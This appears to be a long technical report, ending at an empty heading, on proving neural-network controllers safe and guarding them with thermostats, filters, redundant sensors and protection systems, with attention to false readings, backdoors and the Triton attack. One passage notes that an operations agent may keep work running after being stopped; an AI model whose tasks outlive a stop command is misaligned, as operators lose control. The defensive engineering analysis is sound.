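In the example server room, a network that always set cooling to 7.9 kW would be perfectly robust, because no false reading could change its output. But the servers produce 8 kW of heat, so the room would warm by 0.01 °C a minute, from 25 to 32 °C in under 12 hours.

A network with very fragile outputs can still keep the room safe. Suppose its output jumps from 4 to 12 kW as the reading passes 25 °C. A tiny error near 25 °C can then change the cooling by 8 kW, so a verifier would refute almost any robustness claim there. But the room warms or cools by at most 0.4 °C a minute, and the network switches back as soon as the reading crosses 25 °C again. If the thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C, a room that starts at 25 °C stays between 23.6 and 26.4 °C.

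*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that only slows down if it mistakes a sunny road for a rainy one, but can crash if it makes the opposite mistake. A certificate that the network's answer never changes rules out both mistakes, so it can be stricter than safety requires.

### Every temperature the room could reach

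A reachable set contains every state a system could be in at a given time, across all its possible starting states and disturbances. Suppose the server room has its original network again and starts between 25 and 26 °C, and each reading may be wrong by up to 1 °C. The first reading then lies between 24 and 27 °C, and the network sets a power between 6 and 11 kW.

A method that tracks how cooling depends on temperature gives a narrower range of possible room temperatures than a crude method that treats the two as unrelated. The crude method combines the hottest room, at 26 °C, with the least cooling, 6 kW, and concludes that the room could reach 26.2 °C after a minute. These two values cannot occur together, because the network sets 6 kW only when the reading is 24 °C or lower, which means the true temperature is at most 25 °C. When the true temperature is 26 °C, the reading is at least 25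 °C, so the network sets at least 8 kW and the room does not warm.

| Time | Temperature and cooling treated as unrelated | Relation kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 24.7 to 26.2 °C | 24.8 to 26.0 °C |
| 10 minutes | 21.3 to 28.0 °C | 24.1 to 26.0 °C |
| 30 minutes | 13.3 to 32.0 °C | 24.0 to 26.0 °C |

The crude upper bound rises by 0.2 °C a minute and causes a false alarm after half an hour, when it reaches 32 °C, although the room never exceeds 26 °C.

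Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, measured the same effect for a small network controlling a simulated object that moves along a line. When the analysis treated the network and the motion separately, the computed range of positions and speeds was about 655,000 times larger than the range seen in sampled runs. Analysing them together cut this to 1,590 times, and splitting the starting states into 16 groups cut it to 34 times. Even the last calculation took about a quarter of a second.

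### Guarantees with no time limit

A reachable set usually covers a limited period, but a system that starts inside an invariant set never leaves it. With errors of up to 1 °C, the range from 24 to 26 °C is invariant for the server room. The room cannot warm at 26 °C or cool at 24 °C, and from any temperature in between it cannot pass either end of the range within a minute.

A Lyapunov function can show that a system also settles at its target. It gives each state a number V, which must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and which must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step:

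V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state)

The system must also stay in the region where this condition holds. For the server room, V can be the distance from 25 °C. Between 24 and 26 °C, the network can reduce that distance by a fifth each minute if the thermometer is accurate, so κ is 0.2 and the room approaches 25 °C.

Sensor errors can keep V from shrinking to zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for this case. If disturbances add at most v to V at each step, a system that starts with V no higher than v/κ stays at or below that level. In the server room, an error of 1 °C adds at most 0.2 °C a minute, so v/κ is 0.2/0.2 = 1 °C, which again gives the range from 24 to 26 °C.

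A barrier function shows that a system stays out of danger, but not where it settles. Its value, h, is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It must never fall faster than α·h for some fixed α, so the system must approach danger more slowly as it gets closer. For the server room, h can be 32 °C minus the temperature, with α = 0.05 per minute. This allows warming of up to 0.3 °C a minute at 26 °C, but only 0.05 °C a minute at 31 °C. If the network recalculated continuously, the room would warm by at most 0.2 °C a minute below 26 °C and not at all above it, so the condition would hold. Engineers also use barrier functions to correct commands during operation.

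A verifier can check such conditions by treating the network, the plant and V as one long formula. Li, Zhong and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which accepts only a box of states (one range for each variable), but invariant sets often have other shapes. They therefore use it to check that for every state in the box, either V is above a chosen level, or V shrinks and the next state is still in the box. If V had to shrink throughout the box, the check would often fail even when a valid proof exists.

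Finding a suitable V is also difficult. Researchers often train a second neural network to calculate it, but training uses a finite number of states, and the proof has to cover every state in the region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a procedure that checks the whole region piece by piece after training. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds V to be positive by design, so the verifier only has to check that it shrinks. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that a drone controller was five times faster to verify when its training had used the verifier's bounds instead of a search for counterexamples.

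No method will be fast for every system. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) notes that deciding whether a system settles is NP-hard in general, even if its network has a single neuron. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) adds that exact checks are hard to extend to plants with many variables and to deeper networks.

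### What verification tools achieved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify a controller and plant together. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on twelve benchmarks. For seven benchmarks, at least one tool verified every property. The tools refuted the property of an aircraft controller, and two other benchmarks had some properties verified and others refuted. The last two, a cart balancing a pole and a docking spacecraft, remain unresolved for the full set of starting states.

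| Controlled system | Property to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another | Safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front starts to slow | Verified by all four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Drone | Reaches a set height within 5 seconds | Verified by CORA in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach undecided |
| Simplified aircraft | Sideways position and angles stay within limits for 2 seconds | Refuted by three tools |
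| Cart balancing a pole | Pole upright and cart centred from 8 to 10 seconds | Verified by CORA from a smaller set of starting states |
| Docking spacecraft | Speed stays below a limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | Undecided |

These controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 6 outputs. By comparison, Zhan and colleagues' data-centre network has about 80 inputs and 22 outputs. The proofs also cover seconds of operation, whereas a cooling system runs for years. Sasaki and colleagues reused the 2025 benchmarks and found essentially the same set of verified, refuted and undecided properties, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several of them.

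Training can determine whether a proof about a network is practical. In one benchmark, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained for robustness, using whole sets of nearby states instead of single states. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds and split the starting positions into 640 parts for the ordinary controller, compared with 22 seconds and 25 parts for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.

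Robust training does not guarantee that the whole system stays within its limits. In a double-pendulum benchmark, three tools showed that the system could exceed its limits with the controller labelled "more robust", while two proved that it stayed within them with the "less robust" one. The limits were tighter for the first controller, so the results do not show which controller is better.

In the spacecraft case, the simulated flights were stable, but the reachable set that CORA computed grew too large to prove anything. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds in each direction. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the property being checked, which is nonlinear because it compares speed with distance, each of which is the square root of a sum of squares. An undecided result like this is not evidence of danger, but it doesn't guarantee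 safety either.

### From a camera image to a safe action

The server room's controller reads a temperature directly. A car or robot may instead use a neural network to estimate what its camera sees, then pass the estimate to a controller. Ma and colleagues observe in their survey of robots and vehicles that such systems rarely pass on the estimate's uncertainty.

Yang and colleagues pass the network's guarantee on to the controller. Their network uses an image to estimate how well a car's tyres grip the road, and the controller then chooses the highest speed at which it can keep the car stable. They use randomised smoothing, but take the median of the estimates from noisy copies of the image instead of a vote. If an attacker's total change to the image is no larger than the standard deviation of the noise, the median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the estimates. The controller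 must keep the car stable for every grip value in that range. Allowing for larger attacks widens the range, so the car has to drive more slowly.

The tests used images from a driving simulator, two sets of real road images, and a mathematical model of the car. An attack on the ordinary system raised the measure of instability from 0 to 200 on all three image sets. With the certified range, it stayed at 0, and the permitted speed was at most about 1% lower. A version that sorted roads into categories such as "rain" and "snow" improved less. On the simulator images, its instability under attack was still 6.4 at best, presumably because some attacks were larger than the certificate covered.

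The guarantee assumes that the range contains the true grip. Smoothing provably limits how far an attacker can move the median, but the median could be wrong without any attack, for example on a type of road missing from the training data. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) reduces this problem for estimating a camera's position. It uses a target of known shape to calculate a range of positions that must include the true one. The method worked on real noisy images, although more noise generally widens the range.

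Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, extend the proof from the network to the movement that follows. They model geometric changes to the image because small independent changes to pixels describe many real effects poorly. They connect each possible state of the system to the images its camera could produce, then compute reachable sets for the complete loop. So far they have tested this on benchmark problems. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports that learned controllers can handle complex images but are still hard to certify, while methods with guarantees mostly require simple systems with few variables.

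### Buildings and power grids

Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, certified a network that sets heating and cooling targets to keep all eight zones of a simulated building between 20 and 26 °C. They recorded many states and the temperatures that followed ten minutes later. If every possible state is close to a recorded one, and similar states lead to similar temperatures, the recorded temperatures limit what the others can be. They calculated that the temperature following an unrecorded state would be within 0.997 °C of a recorded one. They subtracted this from 3 °C, half the width of the permitted range, and reported a safety margin of 2.003 °C.

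The proof also requires a separate margin for room temperature. Every recorded temperature must be at least 0.997 °C inside the limits, or roughly between 21 and 25 °C. Ziadi and colleagues report only that the temperatures stayed within the limits of 20 and 26 °C. They also estimated the building's maximum response to changes from the steepest response in their data, and the true maximum could be steeper. The result is therefore weaker than a proof from a known model of the building, and it covers only conditions like those in the data.

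The certified network also differs from the networks that produced the best-known results in the same work. One learned controller used 27.6% less energy than conventional rules but broke the comfort limits 37.8% of the time. Another used 2.4% less energy and broke the limits 15.4% of the time. Ziadi and colleagues retrained this second controller with 99% of the weight on comfort to obtain a certificate. They found that controllers with more weight on energy respond more sharply and are harder to certify.

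In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steady the frequency of a small power grid with diesel generators and wind turbines. When demand suddenly rises, the network makes the turbines release some of the energy in their rotating parts. The training required a Lyapunov function for the network combined with a linear grid model that has only four variables.

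This guarantees that the frequency settles in the simplified model, but not that it stays within its safe limits before it settles, because the Lyapunov condition leaves out the change in demand. Kamal and colleagues checked those limits by simulating a more detailed grid with 33 connection points. They write in their summary that the frequency always stays within the limits, but in their list of contributions they claim only that it stays close to them.

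Researchers have verified larger grids with other methods. *Power System CBFs* (2026) cites work that used reachable sets to verify stability and voltage limits on a standard test grid with 30 connection points, without simplifying the model. Neither the building result nor the grid result involved real equipment. None of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks is a chemical or other process plant.

### When the assumptions fail

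The server-room proof assumes that the network recalculates every minute. If a software fault stretched the interval to ten minutes, a room at 26 °C would overshoot to 24 °C, return to 26 °C and never settle, even with an accurate thermometer. With forty minutes between calculations, a room at 24 °C would warm to 32 °C. Bulusu warns of this kind of failure in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, where a late task on the controller's computer invalidates a correct stability proof. In ARCH-COMP, the assumed timing changed the result for a pendulum controller. Three tools verified the controller with command updates every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which assumed continuous updates, found that it broke its limits.

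Equipment also changes with age. Valves stick and motors lose force, as Bulusu points out, so a model that was accurate when engineers wrote the proof may become wrong. Some models are only approximate from the start. Ladner and colleagues describe a simulated drone whose physics is modelled by a small neural network. A proof about that simulation applies to a real drone only if someone also bounds the network's error.

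A proof may cover only a few of the states a system could start in. For the cart and pole, CORA used 40% of the original range of starting values for each of four variables, which is less than 3% of the original combinations. This matters after a power failure or an attack, when a controller may take over a plant in an unusual state.

The limits on disturbances need similar attention. If the servers in the example produced 10 kW instead of 8 kW, a thermometer error of 1 °C could let the room reach 27 °C. The 1 °C limit on the error is reasonable for a working thermometer, but an attacker could exceed it without a safeguard such as the second thermometer described earlier. A person's choices can also be a disturbance. In an ARCH-COMP benchmark on avoiding aircraft collisions, one starting condition was safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the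 pilot chose the worst.

Retraining changes the network's weights, so the old proof no longer applies. Changes to the plant also invalidate any proof based on the old plant, and engineers would have to repeat it even if the controller kept working, as it did at the distillation column in Japan. Repeating a proof is a small burden if verification takes 2.3 seconds and a larger one if it takes an hour or requires a year of new data.

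Even a correct proof can be about the wrong property. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* compares studies that define comfort as the distance from a set temperature with studies that use the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants. It argues that engineers must state the permitted range and measure violations in the same terms as the guarantee. In the server room, the proof guarantees that the temperature at the thermometer stays below 26 °C. If a blocked vent makes the air around one rack 6 °C hotter than the air at the thermometer, it can reach nearly 32 °C while the proved property still holds.

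## Can a separate safeguard take the place of a proof?

A separate safeguard can often take the place of a proof about the neural network, provided that a simple device can measure the danger and a safe action is available in time. Engineers can then leave the network unverified and add a run-time safeguard, a separate mechanism that checks or overrides the network while it operates. They still have to prove that the safeguard works, but it is usually much simpler than the network. That proof depends on the safeguard's sensors, timing and equipment, which an attacker may also be able to interfere with.

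### A thermostat that can overrule the network

Suppose the example server room gets a conventional thermostat with its own sensor. At 30 °C, the thermostat disconnects the neural network and turns on full cooling (12 kW), which cools the room by 0.4 °C a minute. At 26 °C, the thermostat returns control to the network.

If an attacker fixes the network's thermometer at 24 °C, the network sets only 6 kW. The room warms from 26 to 30 °C in 20 minutes, the thermostat cools it back down in 10, and the cycle repeats for as long as the attack lasts. The equipment never reaches 32 °C, the temperature at which heat damages it. This argument takes only a few lines and doesn't use the network's weights.

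The arrangement is a simple case of the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the plant safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't have to perform as well as the main controller. The thermostat wastes electricity, but this matters little if it rarely takes over.

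The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover the plant, which may be well before anything is unsafe. At 31.9 °C the server room is still safe, but if the network is setting 6 kW and switching takes a minute, the room reaches 32.1 °C. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) describes confusing safe states with recoverable ones as a common error. The backup also needs enough power to undo what the main controller did. If the servers produced 14 kW of heat, the room would keep warming by 0.2 °C a minute even at full cooling, and the thermostat would only delay the damage by ten minutes.

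### How a limit on the network buys time

A real thermostat takes time to act, because its sensor warms slowly and the cooling plant needs time to reach full power. The time available depends on the least cooling the room may be getting when it passes 30 °C.

| Heat from the servers | Least cooling before the switch | Time available | Time available if the thermostat reads 1 °C low |
|---|---|---|---|
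| 8 kW | 6 kW | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 8 kW | 0 kW | 2.5 minutes | 1.25 minutes |
| 10 kW | 6 kW | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 kW | 0 kW | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

With 8 kW of heat, proving that the network always provides at least 6 kW of cooling gives the thermostat four times as long to act, because at most 2 kW is left to warm the room. Without that proof, a thermostat that needed ten minutes would have to take over at 24 °C. The room normally stays at 25 °C, so the network would never be in control.

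Engineers can also enforce the 6 kW minimum with a limiter, a few lines of separate software that raise any lower command to 6 kW. A limiter is easier to check than a large network, and it still works if someone has planted a backdoor in the network. For a fixed limit on the output, a safeguard can therefore replace a proof about the network. Neither the limiter nor a proof helps if an attacker can send commands directly to the cooling plant. In that case, the engineer should assume that only 2.5 minutes are available.

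The closed-loop proof in the previous section covers the network and the room together. It shows something a limiter cannot guarantee, that the room stays between 24 and 26 °C if the thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C, so the thermostat should never have to act under those conditions. If the thermometer's error is larger, the proof no longer applies, but the thermostat still protects the equipment.

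### Correcting individual commands

An action filter leaves the network in control but changes any command that would break a safety condition, usually to the nearest permitted one. At 31 °C, for example, the barrier function from the previous section limits the server room's warming to 0.05 °C a minute, which requires at least 7.5 kW of cooling. If a false reading causes the network to command 6 kW, the filter sends 7.5 kW instead. At 28 °C, it would leave the 6 kW command unchanged.

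The filter interferes less than the thermostat but needs more information. The 7.5 kW figure assumes that the servers produce 8 kW of heat. If they produced 10 kW, the filter would allow too little cooling and the room could pass 32 °C. The thermostat works for any heat output below 12 kW, so it doesn't need the exact figure.

A filter also protects only the limits that engineers write into it. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no violations of the protected limits in six simulated control tasks, but the systems broke limits on speed and angle that the filter did not cover. Controllers trained with a penalty for breaking any limit broke none. In a separate test, a simulated walking robot exceeded even its protected speed limit in 2.4% of steps.

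*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri et al., 2026) describes a filter for a simulated flat that has to use less energy when the grid operator asks. The filter divides the energy still allowed by the time remaining, so 6 kWh left for three hours gives an average of 2 kW. It uses this average to adjust the heating valve. The filter guaranteed that the flat met the operator's requests, but the temperature left the comfortable range slightly more often than without it.

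Some filters are much simpler. In the occupied house described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a fixed software layer blocked every set point below 17 °C, whichever controller was running.

### Tests on a pendulum, a rover and a power grid

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems with real equipment. In both, the network ran in one isolated part of a computer, while the monitor and backup ran in another, so that malicious software in the network's part could not alter the safeguard.

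In the first experiment, a network with 769 parameters balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm. The researchers had estimated the range of angles and speeds from which the backup controller could recover. After a strong push, the network moved the pendulum towards the edge of this range. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pendulum and then returned control to the network.

The system had to finish each cycle within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds. The monitor also checks that the network's outputs arrive on time and can switch to the backup if they don't. A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the effect of each command before sending it. Nesti and colleagues omitted this step because time and computing power were limited, and because their estimate of the recoverable range was cautious. They saw no failures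 from omitting it.

The second experiment used a four-wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. A laser sensor measured the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safeguard limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. This prevented a collision even when the researchers sent the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in its path, the safeguard ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

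Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, but the safeguard slowed it near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor. They admit this may not count as a proper cyberattack. The attack changed the network's output but not the laser readings, which both the network and the safeguard used, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if those readings were false.

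The rover also depended on a speed limit built into the network, whose final layer could not output more than 1 m/s. Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the sides small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only two metres wide, and they considered the smaller zones sufficient at 1 m/s. With the same braking force, a rover travelling at 3 m/s would need nine times the distance to stop.

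In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), Damare, Roy and colleagues tested the safeguard against inputs designed to mislead the network. In a detailed simulation of a small power grid, a network controlled the voltage from solar panels and reached the target voltage in about 30% less time than the conventional backup controller. For each of three grid layouts, the researchers tried 100,000 starting states and looked for small changes that would make the network give a harmful command. They found 8, 6 and 5 such cases. All 19 broke the voltage limit when the network acted alone, but none did with the safeguard.

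These results show that a safeguard can contain a fragile network, but the attacker did not falsify the monitor's own readings. In another test, with a controller that kept raising the voltage, the monitor switched an average of about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed its limit. Switching this late gives the network as much freedom as possible but leaves little time for any delay.

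### Protection systems and the Triton attack

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have used independent protection systems for decades. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, computer, and valves or breakers, and it shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a limit. It does this whatever the cause, so it works the same way with a learned controller as with a conventional one. Yokogawa's learned controllers, for example, operate under the protection of such systems.

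Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, simulated an attack on a steam boiler at a commercial fertiliser plant. The attack set off an alarm, but the boiler's water level fell so quickly that the normal recovery procedure could not stop it. A separate protection system then shut the boiler down, which prevented further harm but interrupted production.

A separate safeguard is effective when it fails independently of whatever causes the danger. If a dangerous situation arises once a year and the protection system fails one time in 100, an accident should happen about once a century. This calculation assumes that the two events are unrelated, but an attacker can disable the protection first and then create the dangerous situation.

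In 2017, attackers came close to doing this at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They reached a computer that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers and installed malware, now known as Triton, that could rewrite those controllers. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. Nobody was hurt. If the malware had worked, the attackers could have switched off the protection without anyone noticing until the plant needed it.

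Triton shows that a safeguard with software and a network connection needs protection too, although the attack did not involve a learned controller. The safety controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. A thermostat wired directly to the cooling plant has no program for a remote attacker to rewrite, and its commands can still reach the plant if an attacker blocks the controller's data network.

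### When the safeguard's readings are false

If the thermostat used the same thermometer as the network, both would fail if the reading stuck at 24 °C. A second thermometer of the same model might have the same design fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different kinds of sensors or algorithms because identical copies can fail in the same way.

Suppose the safeguard has two thermometers, which read 24 °C and 31 °C, and an attacker may control either one. The safeguard cannot tell which reading is true. With a third thermometer it could, because at least two of the three would be correct and would agree. More generally, Al-Eryani proves that to keep a plant safe without unnecessary interruptions when an attacker controls q sensors, the monitor must still be able to work out the safety-relevant condition after losing any 2q sensors. If all the sensors are thermometers measuring the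 same temperature, the monitor needs at least 2q + 1 of them. The exact result assumes no measurement noise.

Even with too few sensors, the monitor can keep the plant safe by acting on the worst condition that fits the readings. In the server room, it would treat the temperature as 31 °C and turn on full cooling. But an attacker who controls one thermometer could then trigger full cooling at any time, or a shutdown in a plant whose fallback is to shut down.

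Al-Eryani compared several monitors in a simulation of traffic load in a small mobile phone network. When one monitor accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings, the load deviation grew to 52.9 times its limit, while the monitor's estimate fell below a tenth of the limit. A monitor that assumed the worst case kept the deviation to 0.58 of the limit. A few protected sensors can also be more useful than many exposed ones. In another layout, adding a third measurement that the attacker could not influence let the monitor work correctly even if all six others were false.

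Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, applied the same principle to a real drone with two sets of position and speed measurements, one of them falsified. Their filter works out every position the drone could be in and permits only commands that are safe for all of them. The drone stayed within its boundary. When the filter could find no such command, it made the drone stop and hover.

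### Plants that cannot simply stop

Stopping is a convenient fallback for a drone in still air or a rover in a corridor. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports a filter that prevented every violation for a simulated car. The filter could do this because the car is known to be safe once stopped.

Other systems have no state that is safe in all conditions. Abbas and colleagues describe a factory robot that would drop its load in an emergency stop, and a chemical reactor whose recovery procedure sends extra gas to a cleaning unit that may already be near its limit. Cutting off customers can protect an electricity grid, but some of them may need the power to stay alive. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes fallbacks that reduce service gradually. A grid would rotate power cuts while sparing clinics and lifts, and traffic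 lights would return to fixed timings. Operators would check these plans beforehand in drills and simulations.

Fallbacks can also conflict. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that safety depends on how controllers interact when several act independently. For example, if the fallbacks for two thermostats each rely on full power from the same cooling plant, they may not both get it.

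Stopping an operations agent may not stop its work, because the agent may already have scheduled a restart or started a database change on another machine. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* states the requirement in its title. Even then, stopping a database change halfway may leave the data unusable, so the system needs a way to finish or reverse the change.

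### Alarms that come too late or too often

Abbas and colleagues give the example of a water tank that overflows at a level of 100. An alarm sounds at 90, but under attack the level rises so fast that the response starts only at 96. The inlet valve then takes about 3 seconds to close, while the water rises by 1.5 units a second. The level reaches 100.5 and the tank overflows, although the alarm worked and the operator did the right thing.

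Their software searched for attacks of this kind on models of three industrial test systems. In 392 of 517 scenarios, the system detected the attack but the recovery procedure then failed or created a new danger. The median time left at the alarm was 5 to 18 seconds, depending on the system. Tighter security settings cut the number of failures to 111. These figures don't show how often ordinary attacks would succeed, because the software was built to find this weakness. Two more general attack generators produced such failures in only 7 to 8% of their scenarios.

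Setting a monitor to raise the alarm earlier leaves more time to respond but also causes more false alarms. If a monitor checks the server room once a minute and is wrong once in 1,000 checks, it raises about 1.4 false alarms a day. With one real attack every ten years, staff would see over 5,000 false alarms for each real alarm. They might well raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. An attacker could encourage this by setting off the alarm repeatedly.

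### People as a safeguard

A person who approves commands or watches for trouble is also a run-time safeguard and can fail in similar ways. If the operator's screen shows the false 24 °C reading, 6 kW of cooling looks reasonable. Like the thermostat, the operator needs independent information to catch the error.

People also need time to understand a situation before they act. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car asked them to. The drivers were under no time pressure, so the results don't show how fast they would react in an emergency. But many of the industrial attacks left less time than the slowest drivers took, and a plant operator may also have to find the cause. In the server room, an operator has a fair chance of responding within 10 minutes but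 might easily miss a limit of 2.5 minutes.

Reliable automation can make people less attentive. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flying task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these participants missed it about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without the aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, and trained operators may do better, though an operator who has approved thousands of good commands has little reason to expect a bad one.

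Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the routine practice operators need while leaving them to handle the hardest situations. A later simulator study of 16 airline pilots, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), partly supports this. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact even when they rarely practised them, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Operators at the distillation column may face a similar problem if they have to set the valves themselves after years of automatic control, so they need regular practice.

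People are more useful as a safeguard when they don't have to react within seconds. After the rover's safeguard stopped it, a person had to confirm before the network could drive again. Because the rover was stationary, the person had time to look at the corridor and find out what had gone wrong.

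## What do safety standards and laws require before a machine acts alone?

None of the main standards and laws requires a robustness certificate before a neural network may control equipment alone. The long-established safety standards set numerical limits on how often a protective function may fail, but testing alone cannot show that a neural network meets the stricter limits. Newer AI rules explicitly mention attacks, but mostly let the company that builds or runs the system decide how much resistance is enough.

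### How functional safety sets a target

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly. For example, a thermostat may have to turn on full cooling at 30 °C. The main international standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Several industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants.

Engineers start from the accident they want to prevent. Suppose a dangerous condition arises at a plant about once a year, and the company will tolerate one accident in 500 years. The protective function may then fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it.

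The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, each level limits the chance of failure per use. The limit is 1 in 10 for SIL 1, 1 in 100 for SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 for SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. The function in the example therefore falls within SIL 2. If the plant needs the function more often or all the time, the level limits dangerous failures per hour:

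| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| SIL 2 | One in 1 million hours | 3 million hours, or 340 years |
| SIL 3 | One in 10 million hours | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | One in 100 million hours | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years |

A learned controller would have to meet an hourly limit on dangerous failures if its correct output were the only thing keeping the plant safe, but usually it isn't. IEC 61508 lets engineers treat the controller as ordinary equipment if a separate protective function keeps the plant safe. They must then assume that the controller fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, however good its record is. An unverified network can therefore run a plant under this standard, and the numerical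 target applies to the protective function, which is the thermostat in the example server room.

### Why testing cannot reach the target

The last column of the table uses the earlier rule that T hours without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/T failures per hour. Showing that the failure rate is below one per ten million hours therefore takes 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. Zhan and colleagues' network ran for 2,000 hours, about one fifteen-thousandth of that.

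A thousand identical controllers could collect 30 million hours in under three and a half years. But a single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, and retraining the network would restart the count. In simulation, 100 computers running at 1,000 times normal speed would finish the 30 million hours in less than two weeks. The result would apply to the simulator, though, and not necessarily to the real plant. If the developers had left blocked vents out of the simulator, more simulated hours would not show what a blocked vent does.

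IEC 61508 therefore supplements software testing with prescribed methods for developing and checking the software, which are stricter at higher SILs. It does so because a programming error, unlike a worn relay that fails at random, produces the same failure whenever the same conditions occur. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof for verifying software at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4, where developers must justify leaving it out. Many of the other methods, such as reviewing code against a detailed design, assume that a person wrote the software's rules, so they are hard to apply to a network's weights.

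### Why a failure rate does not describe an attacker

The chance that a controller fails on its next input can be written as

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · F(x),

where p(x) is the chance of receiving input x, and F(x) is 1 if that input causes a dangerous failure and 0 if it does not. Testing in ordinary conditions estimates this sum for the inputs that the plant normally produces. An attacker replaces p(x) with a choice. If the attacker can send even one input for which F(x) is 1, the chance of failure on the next step is 100%, however rare that input used to be.

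The backdoored cooling network described earlier is an extreme case. A room that stays near 25 °C never triggers the backdoor, so the network could run for 30 million hours without a failure and appear to meet the SIL 3 limit. An attacker who knew the trigger could still ruin the servers in minutes.

Estimating how often attacks happen would not solve the problem, because the rate depends on who wants to harm the plant and what they know, and it can change in a day if someone publishes a working attack. Identical controllers also don't fail independently under attack. A thousand controllers provide a thousand separate chances to observe a part wearing out, but an input that defeats one copy of their network will probably defeat them all.

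To judge how well a system resists attack, an engineer needs to know whether an attacker can send it any harmful input. A robustness certificate can establish this for a stated set of inputs.

IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats when malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and refers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, for the details. Like IEC 61508, IEC 62443 has four levels, but they depend on the attacker instead of on a failure rate. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 covers attackers with sophisticated methods, specialist skills and extensive resources. Meeting a high level makes it harder for attackers to reach the sensor data, but doesn't show what a neural network would do with a false reading that gets through.

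### Technical standards for AI in safety functions

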